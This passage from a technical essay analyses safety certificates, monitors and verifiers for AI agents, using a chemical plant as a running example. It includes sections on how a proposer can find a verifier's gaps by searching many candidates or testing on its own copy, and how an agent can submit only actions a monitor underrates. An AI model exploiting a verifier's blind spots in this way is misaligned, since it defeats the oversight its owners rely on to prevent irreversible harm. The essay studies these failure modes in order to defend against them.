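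A bad reading therefore doesn't prove that the first certificate was wrong. If one plant's risk has risen from 0.1% to 10%, its owners can't tell from this alone whether they were unlucky or their model is bad. With 1,000 plants that each started at 0.1%, the owners should expect at most ten to reach 10%. If 50 did, and the plants' problems were unrelated, the model would almost certainly be wrong.

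### When the agent may change its plan

The verifier can accept any number of new plans without weakening the original guarantee, as long as each new plan's risk-to-go is no higher than the old plan's, with both computed given the present history.

The proof follows the risk-to-go through a change of plan. Until the change, it stays level on average. At the change, it stays the same or falls. Afterwards, the risk-to-go of the new plan stays level on average. So for a run with one change,

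P(failure) = E[ρ_new at the change] ≤ E[ρ_old at the change] = ρ_0

and the same argument applies to every later change.

The owners' 1% limit doesn't appear in this rule. Suppose the spring inspection finds that the pump is sound, which puts the risk-to-go at 0.2%, and the proposer offers a more productive plan with a risk of 0.9%. The verifier has to refuse, even though 0.9% is below the owners' limit. If it accepted such plans whenever the pump was sound, the risk as seen from January would be 0.2 × 4.2% + 0.8 × 0.9%, or 1.56%. If the pump is worn, the old plan's risk is 4.2%, so the verifier can accept a plan with a 3% risk. January's 1% is an average over both outcomes, so the risk has to stay low when the pump is sound to offset the higher risk when it is worn.

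The rule is slightly stricter than necessary. When the agent switches from a plan with a 4.2% risk to one with a 3% risk, the verifier could record the difference of 1.2 percentage points as a credit for the rest of that run. A later plan could then be up to 1.2 points riskier than the one it replaces, and the risk given what was known in January would still be at most 1%.

Keeping the old plan always satisfies the rule, so the agent never lacks a permitted option. Wang and Gros prove this for a more general rule that lets a new plan be slightly less safe, as long as its probability of finishing safely is at least γ times the old plan's, where γ is just below 1. In their example, an 11-step mission starts with a 98% chance of safety and changes plan ten times with γ at 0.99, which guarantees a final chance of at least 0.98 × 0.99^10, or 88.6%. In 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded,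 because their method of choosing plans was far more cautious than the rule required. A γ of 0.99 is too low for a long run, because after 100 changes only 37% of the original guarantee remains, the same 63% loss as with the renewed budget. If the plant replanned at each of its 365,000 steps and could lose at most half a percentage point in total, each change could lose only about one part in 73 million.

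The verifier has upper bounds on the two plans' risks, not the risks themselves. These bounds are enough if the old certificate supplies a score for every history and that score never rises in expectation. The verifier then compares the new plan's score with the old score at the present history. It must not replace the old score with a cruder estimate. If the old certificate gives 0.4% and a cruder analysis of the same plan gives 0.9%, a new plan at 0.8% would look like an improvement, even though its bound is twice the certified one. Wang and Gros estimate the old plan's safety by simulation at every step, and an estimate that is too pessimistic allows a switch to a riskier plan in the same way, with such errors adding up over a long run.

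### How control engineers handle replanning

Engineers have faced this problem in *model predictive control*, in which a controller measures the state and replans after every action. In the stochastic version, every plan must keep the probability of breaking a limit, such as a maximum temperature, below a set value.

Even if a plan meets this condition at one step, there may be no plan that meets it at the next. Schlüter and Allgöwer (2023), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation*, explain that the first prediction covers everything that might happen, while a measurement rules some of those possibilities out. A larger share of the remaining ones may break the limit. If a large disturbance has pushed the system close to the limit, there may be no plan that satisfies the condition, in which case the controller's optimization problem has no solution.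 Engineers call a controller *recursively feasible* if a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next.

*On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees* (Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger, 2023) shows that the main remedies differ in which state they calculate the probability from.

The probability limit can be applied afresh from the current measured state, looking one step ahead. To ensure that a solution will exist at the next step, the controller treats the next disturbance as random but prepares for the worst possible sequence after it. The guarantee then applies to the system's actual state, and the controller can take advantage of favorable disturbances. But the method requires disturbances to have a known maximum size, and it can be extremely cautious. If a disturbance takes several steps to affect the temperature, the controller guards against the worst case even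 when the owners would tolerate frequent violations.

Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, calculate the probability of safety from the initial state. Their controller applies the safety limits to a *nominal* state, which follows the plan as if there were no disturbances, and leaves a margin for how far the real state may stray. Measurements affect which plan the controller chooses but not which plans are allowed, so a solution always exists, even if disturbances have no maximum size or depend on one another. However, the controller may continue with a plan whose risk, calculated from the present state, is well above the allowed level. It also can't relax its margins after favorable disturbances, which makes it too cautious when the required probability of safety is close to 100%.

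**A state M steps back.** Köhler and colleagues propose a compromise, a controller that treats the first M disturbances as random, plans for the worst case after that, and resets the nominal state to the measured one every M steps. Setting M to 1 gives the first method, and an infinite M gives the second. Engineers can adjust M to suit the system, but they have to find a suitable value, and any finite M still requires a known limit on the size of the disturbances.

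Köhler and colleagues tested all three on a simulated object whose position responds slowly to disturbances. In the first test, the controller had to hold a position at low cost and could exceed a limit up to 30% of the time. In the second, it had to stay as close to the limit as possible and could exceed it up to 10% of the time.

| State used | Test 1: relative cost | Test 1: violations | Test 2: average distance from limit | Test 2: violations |
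|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1.00 | 27.08% | 0.0171 | 9.485% |
| M steps back (35 in test 1, 2 in test 2) | 1.09 | 5.75% | 0.0041 | 0.008% |
| Current | 1.20 | 0.00% | 0.0006 | 0.005% |

The initial-state method had the lowest cost in the first test, where it used most of the permitted violations. In the second test, it couldn't use measurements to tell when it had room to move closer to the limit, so it stayed about 28 times farther away than the current-state method. It still exceeded the limit far more often. Both tests count violations at single steps, from which the object recovers. If the danger were an explosion, the owners would still have to add up the risks of the steps.

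#### The flat tire

Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object to relying on the initial state. A driver may have good reason before a journey to think that a puncture is unlikely, but that estimate is useless once a puncture has happened and the driver has to fix the tire. They also find it absurd for a controller to refuse to start from a state that it would accept if it arrived there later.

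Their own controller always plans from the measured state. If no plan meets the limits, it widens them by as little as possible, and they prove that the expected amount of widening needed falls to zero over time. This is reasonable for a room that may get a little too warm, but not for the chemical plant, because widening the pressure limit in the software doesn't change how much pressure the reactor can withstand.

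The objection is right about what the driver should do next, but the original guarantee still holds, because 1% of all journeys that begin with a 1% risk of a puncture still have one. The replacement rule keeps this guarantee while using the measurement, because it compares both plans from the present state. Köhler and colleagues remark that the Wang and Gros approach doesn't seem to have the initial-state method's problem when the required safety is close to 100%.

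However, the rule still allows the driver to continue on the flat tire, because it always permits keeping the old plan. The owners could add a second rule that requires the agent to switch to the safest plan the verifier has certified, which may be the backup policy, if the risk-to-go rises above some level. Adding this rule can only lower the total risk.

### Repeating a statistical test

New observations can also reveal that an assumption behind a certificate is false. Suppose the plant's certificates assume that the chance of a pump stalling at any step is at most 1 in 1,000, whatever has happened before. An engineer could check this with a standard test at the 5% level, which has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. But that limit applies only if the engineer runs the test once, on an amount of data chosen in advance. If the engineer repeats the test after every step and stops at the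 first alarm, each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm, and the overall chance can exceed 5%.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015), which deals with website experiments, notes that with repeated checking the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% as the data grow. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested this on 1,000 simulated surveys in which the true effect was zero. Checking the results after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, produced far more false positives than the nominal 5%. A test designed for continuous checking kept the rate below 5%.

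Such tests work like a series of bets against the assumption. The gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and can't go into debt, and the odds are set so that the fortune doesn't grow on average if the assumption is true. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Statisticians call the fortune an *e-process*. *CELEUS* (2026), which uses e-processes to evaluate language models, gives the general rule that rejecting the assumption when the fortune reaches 1/α keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α.

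For the pumps, the engineer could multiply the fortune by 5 after each step with a stall and by 0.99599 after each step without one. If the chance of a stall is at most one in 1,000, the expected fortune after the next step is no higher than the current fortune. Three stalls in the first 450 steps would raise the fortune to about 20.7, and the engineer would reject the assumption. If the true rate were one in 200, the engineer would usually reject it within a day or so. The engineer can check the fortune after every step and stop at any time, and the steps don't have to be independent.

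This flexibility also helps people who choose their next test after seeing the last result, as auditors of AI systems often do. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same mathematics to control the false-alarm rate even if nobody has specified in advance how the auditor will choose tests.

#### False alarms and missed dangers

The pump test limits false alarms but not the chance of missing a real danger. Many monitors for language models have the same gap. *E-valuator* (2025) turns the scores that a checking model gives an agent into a sequential test. It estimates how the scores differ between successful and unsuccessful runs, then raises an alarm when the evidence that a run is unsuccessful is strong enough.

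In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared *E-valuator* with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm when the score first falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold using past runs with known outcomes, and counted a safe run as a false alarm if its score fell below the threshold at any step. The false-alarm rate therefore accounts for repeated checking if future runs resemble the past ones. On mathematics problems, *E-valuator* tended to catch more wrong solutions, but the simpler monitor caught them earlier, about halfway through. One version of *E-valuator* exceeded its false-alarm limit with the language model Mistral-7B, probably because it had to estimate the score distributions that its theory assumes are known.

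Both monitors depended on the quality of the scores. When the scores came from Llama Guard, a model that screens conversations for harmful content, the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the conversations in which people had got a chatbot to behave harmfully. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its test for when a language model can stop reasoning and answer. The guarantee limits false alarms in the signal the test tracks, but not the probability that the early answer is wrong.

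For a safety guarantee, the engineer should instead assume that the system is unsafe and let it act only after strong evidence that it is safe. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) does this for specialized language models that keep learning while in use. In its main example, a hospital requires that no more than 5% of the answers its model releases fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and citations. For each of 15 confidence thresholds, the method bets against the assumption that releasing answers at that threshold is unsafe. It then uses the most permissive threshold with strong enough evidence of safety, or releases nothing if there isn't one.

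With a chosen level of confidence, the share of bad answers stays below 5% plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks as more answers are released. The guarantee requires that less confident answers never have a lower failure rate than more confident ones, and that failure rates don't drift too much. It covers only errors that the automatic check can detect.

Khosravi and Huo's method can collect evidence before it releases any answers, because the automatic check works just as well on answers nobody has seen. The owners of the chemical plant can't cause explosions to collect evidence. They would have to test for warning signs such as stalled pumps, and rely on the model for the link between stalls and explosions. A 5% limit on the share of bad answers is also very different from a limit on the chance that any answer is ever bad, which is the kind of limit needed when failures are irreversible.

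### Estimating the risk-to-go of an AI agent

Nobody can write down the policy of an agent based on a language model and calculate the risk-to-go from it, so *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk-to-go from past runs. In one example, a household robot turns on the stove and then gets a request to fetch a package from the porch. Each action is harmless on its own, but the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

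ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of facts followed another in past runs. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the stove was on at the next step, so ProbGuard puts the probability of that transition at about 17%. These probabilities form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A program uses the chain to calculate the probability that the rest of the run will be safe. If that probability is below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

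Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested it on a simulated household agent that behaved unsafely in 40.63% of tasks and completed 59.38%. Stopping the agent whenever the estimated probability of safety fell below 90% reduced unsafe behavior to 2.60% of tasks, but the agent then completed only 10.42%. With warnings instead of stops at the same threshold, the agent behaved unsafely in 14.07% of tasks and completed 47.74%. If the 2.60% rate applied independently to every task, the chance of unsafe behavior in at least one task would pass 50% after 27 tasks.

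In simulated driving, ProbGuard detected every violation in seven scenarios before it happened. With a threshold of 30%, it intervened only when the estimated risk-to-go was above 70%. It raised no false alarms on safe runs at that threshold, but its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. It raised false alarms in 75% of safe scenarios at a threshold of 50%, and in all of them at 70%.

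With enough runs, the learned chain's probability of safety is guaranteed, with confidence 1 − δ, to be within ε of the true chain's. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that an ε of 10 percentage points and a confidence of 95% would require between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks, where they use a stronger form of the guarantee. They used only 30 runs for each scenario or task, to test whether the monitor would be useful with little data, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models in their experiments. Even if it did, the true risk could still be 10% when the estimated risk was zero, which is ten times the limit at the chemical plant.

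The guarantee also assumes that a Markov chain over the chosen facts describes the agent correctly. If the facts don't include how much water is left in the pot, two situations with very different risks count as the same state, and more data won't separate them. The chain's transition counts come from recorded runs, so they may no longer apply once a warning has changed the agent's behavior.

*DreamGuard* (2026) tries to avoid relying on the present state alone. Its learned model keeps a running summary of everything the agent has done and estimates both the immediate danger of a proposed action and the danger that has built up over the run. It can then allow, hold or block the action.

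A more accurate estimate can still mislead a verifier if the agent uses what it learns to choose which actions to submit. Wang's paper on delegating agents gives a simple case. Half of the possible actions have no risk and half have a risk of 2r. A monitor that reports a risk of r for all of them is right on average. But if the agent can tell the two kinds apart and submits only the dangerous ones, each submitted action has a risk of 2r, and a budget based on the monitor's figures counts only half of the risk the agent takes. The verifier therefore needs a bound that holds given all the information used to choose the action, including information that only the agent used.

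## How errors in the world model grow with the number of steps

To get a bound for the actual chemical plant, the owners have to add to the certificate's bound the largest error the world model could make about the run as a whole. That maximum usually grows with the number of steps, at a rate that depends on the kind of error.

A common measure of error is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that after every possible history, the model's forecast of the next observation is within ε of the truth in total variation. If the model gives a 3% chance of a pressure alarm and ε is 0.0001, the true chance is between 2.99% and 3.01%. (Earlier, ε stood for the chance that the model was wrong. Here it measures how far off the forecasts are.)

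### Swapping the model for the world one step at a time

Under this assumption, the true risk of any policy exceeds its risk in the model by at most Tε:

P_world(τ ≤ T) ≤ P_M(τ ≤ T) + Tε

To prove this, imagine a run whose first k steps follow the world and whose remaining steps follow the model, and let F_k be its probability of failure. Then F_0 is the model's figure and F_T is the true one. Moving from F_(k−1) to F_k changes only step k:

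1. Before step k, both runs follow the world, so they produce the same histories equally often.
2. At step k, one run follows the model and the other follows the world.
3. After step k, both follow the model, so the same outcome at step k leads to the same chance of failure in both.

That chance is between 0 and 1, so its average changes by at most ε when the distribution of outcomes changes by ε. Each swap therefore changes the probability of failure by at most ε, and T swaps change it by at most Tε. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives the same bound, capped at 1, for AI agents that simulate each candidate action before choosing one.

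Suppose a proposer has certified the risk of a whole run at one in a million, and ε is 10⁻⁴. The bound on the true risk is then about 10% for 1,000 steps, nearly all of it from model error. For 10,000 steps, the bound guarantees nothing. If the plant's owners reserve half of their 1% limit for model error, ε must be at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ for a year of 365,000 steps.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve on the linear bound by tracking the overlap between the model's probability distribution and the world's. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of this overlap, so after T steps the two distributions differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.0001, this bound is 9.5% after 1,000 steps and 63% after 10,000.

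An example from the same paper shows that no better bound is possible in general. In the model, the system stays in one state forever, but in the world it has a chance ε at each step of moving permanently to a second state. If the second state is an exploded reactor, the risk of explosion after T steps is zero in the model and exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^T in the world. The plant's model would have this kind of error if it left out a corroded valve seat.

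Many errors do less damage, because they concern things that hardly affect the risk. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states the result in a form that keeps this information. It weights each forecasting error by its effect on the value of what comes next, which here is the risk-to-go. Suppose the model's risk-to-go is never above r while the plant is standing, and its figure for an immediate explosion is off by at most κ. Then each step adds at most

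κ + rε

With r at 1%, κ at one in ten million and ε still at 10⁻⁴, 1,000 steps add 0.11% instead of 10%. So the model can be fairly inaccurate about ordinary temperatures if it is extremely accurate about explosions, but engineers have far less data on explosions.

### When the error grows with the square root of the number of steps

Another measure of error, *relative entropy*, can give a much better bound for long runs. For two distributions P and Q it is

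D(P‖Q) = the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Relative entropies add up along a run. If the figure is at most d after every history, it is at most Td for the whole run. Pinsker's inequality, which Jiang uses to connect the two measures, puts total variation at no more than √(D/2). The model's error about the whole run is therefore at most

√(Td / 2)

For a fair comparison, let d be 2 × 10⁻⁸, which by Pinsker's inequality keeps the total variation at each step within the same 10⁻⁴. The bound then simplifies to ε√T:

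| Steps | Tε | 1 − (1 − ε)^T | ε√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 365,000 | vacuous | almost 100% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | vacuous | almost 100% | 10% |

The certified risk of one in a million makes no visible difference to any of these figures.

The square root appears because random variation hides small biases in common events. Suppose a sensor reads "high" 50% of the time in the model and 50.01% of the time in the world. Over 10,000 readings, the bias adds one high reading on average, while chance typically shifts the total by about 50 in either direction. Outcomes that depend on those readings will therefore be about as likely in the model as in the world.

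However, a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on relative entropy is far stricter than a limit of 10⁻⁴ on total variation. If an explosion has a one in 10,000 chance at each step and the model gives it zero probability, the relative entropy of the world from the model is infinite. In the other direction it is about 10⁻⁴, or 5,000 times the limit. An engineer can use the square-root bound only after ruling out that the model omits disasters that likely.

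Jiang explains that a bound on relative entropy might come from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the recorded data most probable. With enough data, and if the true dynamics are among the available models, the relative entropy is small on average over situations like those in the data. However, the calculation above requires it to be small after every history.

### Errors that feed on themselves

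Many learned models forecast a single next state without probabilities. As Jiang points out, a small distance between forecast and outcome doesn't imply a small total variation. If such a model forecasts 350.01 degrees and the temperature is 350.02, the total variation is 1, the maximum, and the bounds above are useless after one step. The engineer instead has to examine how the distance changes from step to step.

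Suppose the model's temperature starts 0.01 degrees off, and the reaction multiplies any difference in temperature by 1.1 at each step. After 100 steps, the error grows about 13,800-fold, to 138 degrees. If the reaction multiplies differences by 0.9 instead, the error shrinks to less than a millionth of a degree. Now suppose the model makes a new error of 0.01 degrees at every step. With a factor of 1.1, the errors add up to nearly 1,400 degrees after 100 steps, but with a factor of 0.9, the total never exceeds 0.01 / (1 − 0.9), or 0.1 degrees, for any number of steps.

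Engineers call a system *contracting* or *stable* if differences between its states fade over time. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses a strong form of this condition. It requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that a difference between two starting states adds at most Cρ^t times its size to the gap between the states t steps later. The effect of a later difference between two actions must fade at the same rate.

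Measurements can interrupt the growth of these errors. If the agent reads the true temperature at every step, each new forecast starts from that reading, so a certificate for one action relies on only one step of forecasting. A certificate for the backup policy relies on as many steps as a shutdown takes. In an unstable reaction, the backup policy would have to use measurements to correct deviations, because a fixed sequence of valve movements based on a 100-step forecast could leave the reaction far from the predicted state.

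*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured how errors spread in 12 simulated robot tasks, such as lifting a block and opening a drawer. Goyal slightly altered one action, replayed the following actions unchanged, and compared the result with the original run. Over 24 steps, the difference shrank by at least half in no more than 5.5% of situations in any data set. It at least doubled in 3% to 31% of situations. Most of the rest showed no large change.

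In the block-lifting demonstrations, the error grew quickly at first and then leveled off, so 70% of situations counted as unstable over eight steps but only 21% over 24. An engineer who extrapolated from eight steps would badly overestimate the error after 100 steps. Letting the robot's policy replan after every step often stopped the growth but rarely reduced the error. Goyal suggests that robots need explicit training in how to recover from small deviations.

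### How imitation learning dealt with growing errors

Researchers have studied the same problem in *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. The small errors there are in the policy rather than the world model, but much of the mathematics carries over. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the number of steps.

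Suppose the learner picks a wrong action in 0.01% of the situations that the expert encounters. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that it ever departs from the expert's choices is at most 10%. After that, it may face situations the expert never demonstrated and get every later step wrong. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as about 10% of 1,000, or 100. This is T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate. An irreversible failure counts only once per run, so the bound on its probability is Tε. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise gives a quadratic bound for world models, where the bound concerns a reward collected at every step.

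Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner first trains on demonstrations and then acts for itself, while the expert labels the situations it gets into with the right action. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the learner errs at a rate of ε in the situations that it encounters itself, the extra cost is at most

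uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time, like the swap of model and world. In the worst case u is as large as T, but if the expert can recover within a few steps, it stays small. If the cost is the probability of an explosion, u is the largest increase in risk-to-go that one wrong valve movement can cause. At u = 0.1, the bound is a tenth of Tε. The owners would have to let a novice operate the plant to collect the data, though, or use a simulator with errors of its own.

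#### Work since 2024

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain copying can do much better than earlier bounds suggested. If the learner maximizes the probability of the recorded actions, it does not necessarily need more demonstrations to reach a given accuracy on longer runs, because longer demonstrations also contain more evidence. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learner did about as well on long runs as on short ones, or slightly better.

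The result requires that the total payoff of a run stay within a fixed range, that the learner use the same parameters at every step, and that the expert's policy be among those the learner can represent. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the last condition fails. Even if some available model has a squared error of only ε² over whole sequences, standard training can select one with a squared error of order Tε². Changing the score for each step can't remove this dependence on length. Another statistical method can, but it is impractical to compute, and the paper proves, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can come close to it for a simple class of models.

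This case is more relevant to a chemical plant, because none of the equations engineers can fit is likely to describe the plant exactly. Noise in the data can also make the error depend on the length of the run again. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example in which noise in the expert's recorded actions hides the learner's mistakes, so the same visible difference between learner and expert can correspond to a larger real difference over a longer run.

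Simchowitz and colleagues found a worse problem for machines with continuous controls, such as a valve that can open to any angle. They built pairs of systems that are each stable when left alone or controlled by their own expert, but unstable when controlled by the other system's expert. The learner has no model of how its system responds to actions, and the demonstrations don't reveal which of the two it is controlling. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the demonstrations will therefore destabilize one of the systems. Its error can grow in proportion to 1.05^T over T steps, or about 130-fold after 100 steps, up to a ceiling. If the system may be unstable even when left alone, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth.

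They also found ways to avoid exponential growth in the stable case. The learner can commit to several actions at a time, or use a policy whose randomness varies with the situation. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations around the expert's usual path also prevent exponential growth if the expert's own policy is stable. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, showed that rounding continuous actions to a fixed list of values keeps the growth polynomial if the dynamics are stable and the policy is suitably smooth. Goyal's measurements give some reason to check the stability assumption before relying on results like these.

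### When the proposer searches for the verifier's mistakes

The wider a proposer searches, the more actions it finds that pass only because the model underestimates their danger. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts one in 10,000 dangerous valve settings. If the proposer tries 10,000 dangerous settings at random, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 63%

With 100,000 tries it is above 99.99%.

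Even a proposer that intends no harm can get dangerous settings accepted. Suppose it tries a million dangerous settings and 100 safe ones, and the verifier accepts all the safe ones and about 100 of the dangerous ones. Half of the accepted settings are then dangerous. If hotter settings are both more productive and more dangerous, the most productive accepted setting will probably be a dangerous one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Safe World Models* how optimization tends to favor actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. In their example, a robot's model loses track of a hidden obstacle, so its planner picks the path that looks clear.

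The 63% figure assumes independent random tries, and a real search could be more or less likely to find a gap. Ten thousand slight variations on one setting may all pass or fail together, so they may amount to only a few independent tries. A proposer that learns from each refusal, or has its own copy of the verifier, could find a gap in far fewer tries. Even with only one random dangerous candidate at each of the plant's 365,000 steps a year, the verifier would wrongly accept about 36 a year.

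An error bound that covers every candidate at once holds however many candidates the proposer tries. If the model's risk is within ε of the true risk for all of them, the chosen action's true risk is at most its certified risk plus ε. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* proves a similar result for expected reward. Picking the candidate with the best forecast loses at most 2ε compared with the best candidate, since the forecast may be up to ε too high for the chosen candidate and up to ε too low for the best one.

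Data usually support only an average error over the situations in which they were collected. Jiang notes that this average is still usable if the new policy doesn't visit any situation much more often than it occurs in the data. If the ratio of these two frequencies is at most 10, an average error of 10⁻⁴ becomes at most 10⁻³ per step, and the bound for 1,000 steps rises from 10% to 100%. The ratio is infinite if the proposer finds a plan that leads to situations that aren't in the data.

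### What the remedies assume

The verifier could require each certificate to hold under every model that is consistent with the data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes an existing method of this type, *safe policy improvement*, which accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all plausible models. To get a dangerous plan accepted, a proposer would then have to find one that every model in the set underrates. If the chance that the set leaves out the true model is at most p, then

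R_T ≤ (the highest risk under any model in the set) + p

The chance p counts only once for the whole run, like the chance that a proof system's axioms are false. But p may not be small. If the same engineers wrote all the models, every model might leave out the corroded valve seat.

The verifier also has to keep an unknown but fixed quantity constant throughout a run. For example, if a valve's strength is unknown, the verifier should check each possible strength over the whole run. If it instead picks the worst strength again at each step, the highest risk across the set of models can again grow by up to ε per step. A wide set of models also leaves few actions that are acceptable under every model. Delgrange writes that existing methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

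Limiting the search is simpler, but at an error rate of one in 10,000, about 100 random dangerous candidates would use up the owners' 1% limit, so the verifier could allow very few in a year. A cap on submissions also doesn't help if the proposer can test millions of candidates on its own copy of the verifier and submit only the one that passes. The owners would have to limit the proposer's computation or keep part of the check secret from it. They would also have to assume that an error rate measured on ordinary candidates applies to the ones this proposer produces. A quantilizer avoids that assumption, but its trusted distribution has to be very safe.

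The agent can also stay close to situations that the data cover. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the bound with two terms, one for the model's error on the data and one for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected them. Staying close to the data keeps the second term small. Delgrange's example is a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data did not include the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified, and the robot could keep to the corridor or ask a human mentor.

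This assumes the verifier can recognize unfamiliar situations by the features that matter. For example, a corridor can look the same as it did in training even though forklifts have just started using it. The rule also blocks unfamiliar plans that are better and safer than the usual ones.

Delgrange also suggests using the model's estimated error to limit how far ahead the agent plans. With ε at 10⁻⁴ and 0.5% allowed for model error, a plan could cover 50 steps. That makes each plan's certificate informative, but the allowed error still adds up to 10% over 20 plans in a row. A lower total requires smaller errors at each step. The errors could keep shrinking if the model learns from what the agent observes, and if they shrink fast enough, their sum stays finite even for a run that never ends.

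## Bounds that hold at every step while the agent learns

Bayesian learning is one way to reduce a world model's errors. The agent starts with a list of weighted theories about the world, and after every observation it shifts weight towards the theories that predicted it best. If the true theory is on the list, a safety bound can allow for the agent's uncertainty about which theory is true once for the whole run, instead of at every step.

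### One charge for the whole run

Suppose the chemical plant's engineers have 100 theories of how the reaction behaves, and one of them is exactly right. They give each theory a *prior weight* of 1%, which is its probability before the plant starts. For a given policy, the *mixture* probability of an event is the weighted average of its probabilities under the theories:

P_mix(A) = w_1 · P_1(A) + w_2 · P_2(A) + … + w_100 · P_100(A)

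The event A can concern the whole future, such as an explosion at any time in the next century. No term in the sum is negative, so the mixture probability is at least as large as the true theory's own term. If w is the true theory's prior weight, then

P_true(A) ≤ P_mix(A) / w

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) calls this property *dominance*. It doesn't depend on the number of steps. If w is 0.01, the true risk is at most 100 times the mixture risk, even if the run never ends.

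To stay within their 1% limit, the owners need a policy with a mixture risk of at most 0.01%. Dividing this equally among the year's 365,000 steps gives a limit of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step, a hundred times stricter than if they knew the true theory. The factor is still 100 for a ten-year run, whereas the total from an allowance of ε per step for model error would grow tenfold.

With 100 equally weighted theories, a mixture risk of 0.01% means that the risks under all the theories add up to 1%. Such a low risk may still be attainable because the policy can learn as it goes. An agent that opens the valve slightly, watches the temperature and continues only if the reaction stays stable may be safe under every theory, even if no fixed sequence of valve movements is.

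The guarantee becomes very hard to achieve when the list of theories is long. If the reaction depends on ten unknown quantities and the engineers consider 100 values for each, they have 10²⁰ theories. With equal weights, the true risk could be 10²⁰ times the mixture risk, so a 1% guarantee would require a mixture risk of 10⁻²². Hutter favors a universal prior, which covers all computable theories and gives more weight to simpler ones. This helps if the true theory is simple, but each additional bit needed to describe it roughly halves its weight.

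### A finite total of prediction errors

The mixture's forecasts also improve during the run. Hutter measures the error of each forecast by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the forecast and true probabilities:

error at step t = the sum over all outcomes a of (√P_mix(a | history) − √P_true(a | history))²

The expected total of these errors, even over infinitely many steps, is at most ln(1/w), which is about 4.6 when w is 0.01. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* credits Solomonoff with a similar result in 1978 for the squared difference between the probabilities themselves.

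This result is strong for ordinary events. Forecasting a pressure alarm at 50% when its true probability is 60% adds about 0.01 to the total, so the agent can expect to make at most about 455 errors of that size, however long it runs. Using the list of 10²⁰ theories raises the limit on the total only from 4.6 to 46.

The bound is much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose the true theory gives an explosion a one-in-a-million chance at each step, and the other 99 theories rule explosions out. The mixture's initial estimate is then one in a hundred million. This error adds so little to the total that it could continue for 5.7 million steps, or over 15 years at the plant, by which time an explosion would be almost certain. The agent can't learn the true risk from uneventful steps either, because each one slightly favors the theories that rule explosions out.

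Dominance still works in this example. The true risk for the year is 30.6%, and the mixture risk is a hundredth of that, or about 0.3%. This is about 30 times the 0.01% the owners can allow, so the verifier would reject the policy.

The total error can also become infinite if the unknown quantities can take any value in a continuous range, since no single value then has a positive weight. Hutter shows that under mild conditions the bound on the total error grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, n, and that the growing part is (d/2) · ln n for d unknown quantities. But the corresponding dominance factor grows like n^(d/2), so with two unknown quantities it grows as fast as n.

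### The worst plausible theory

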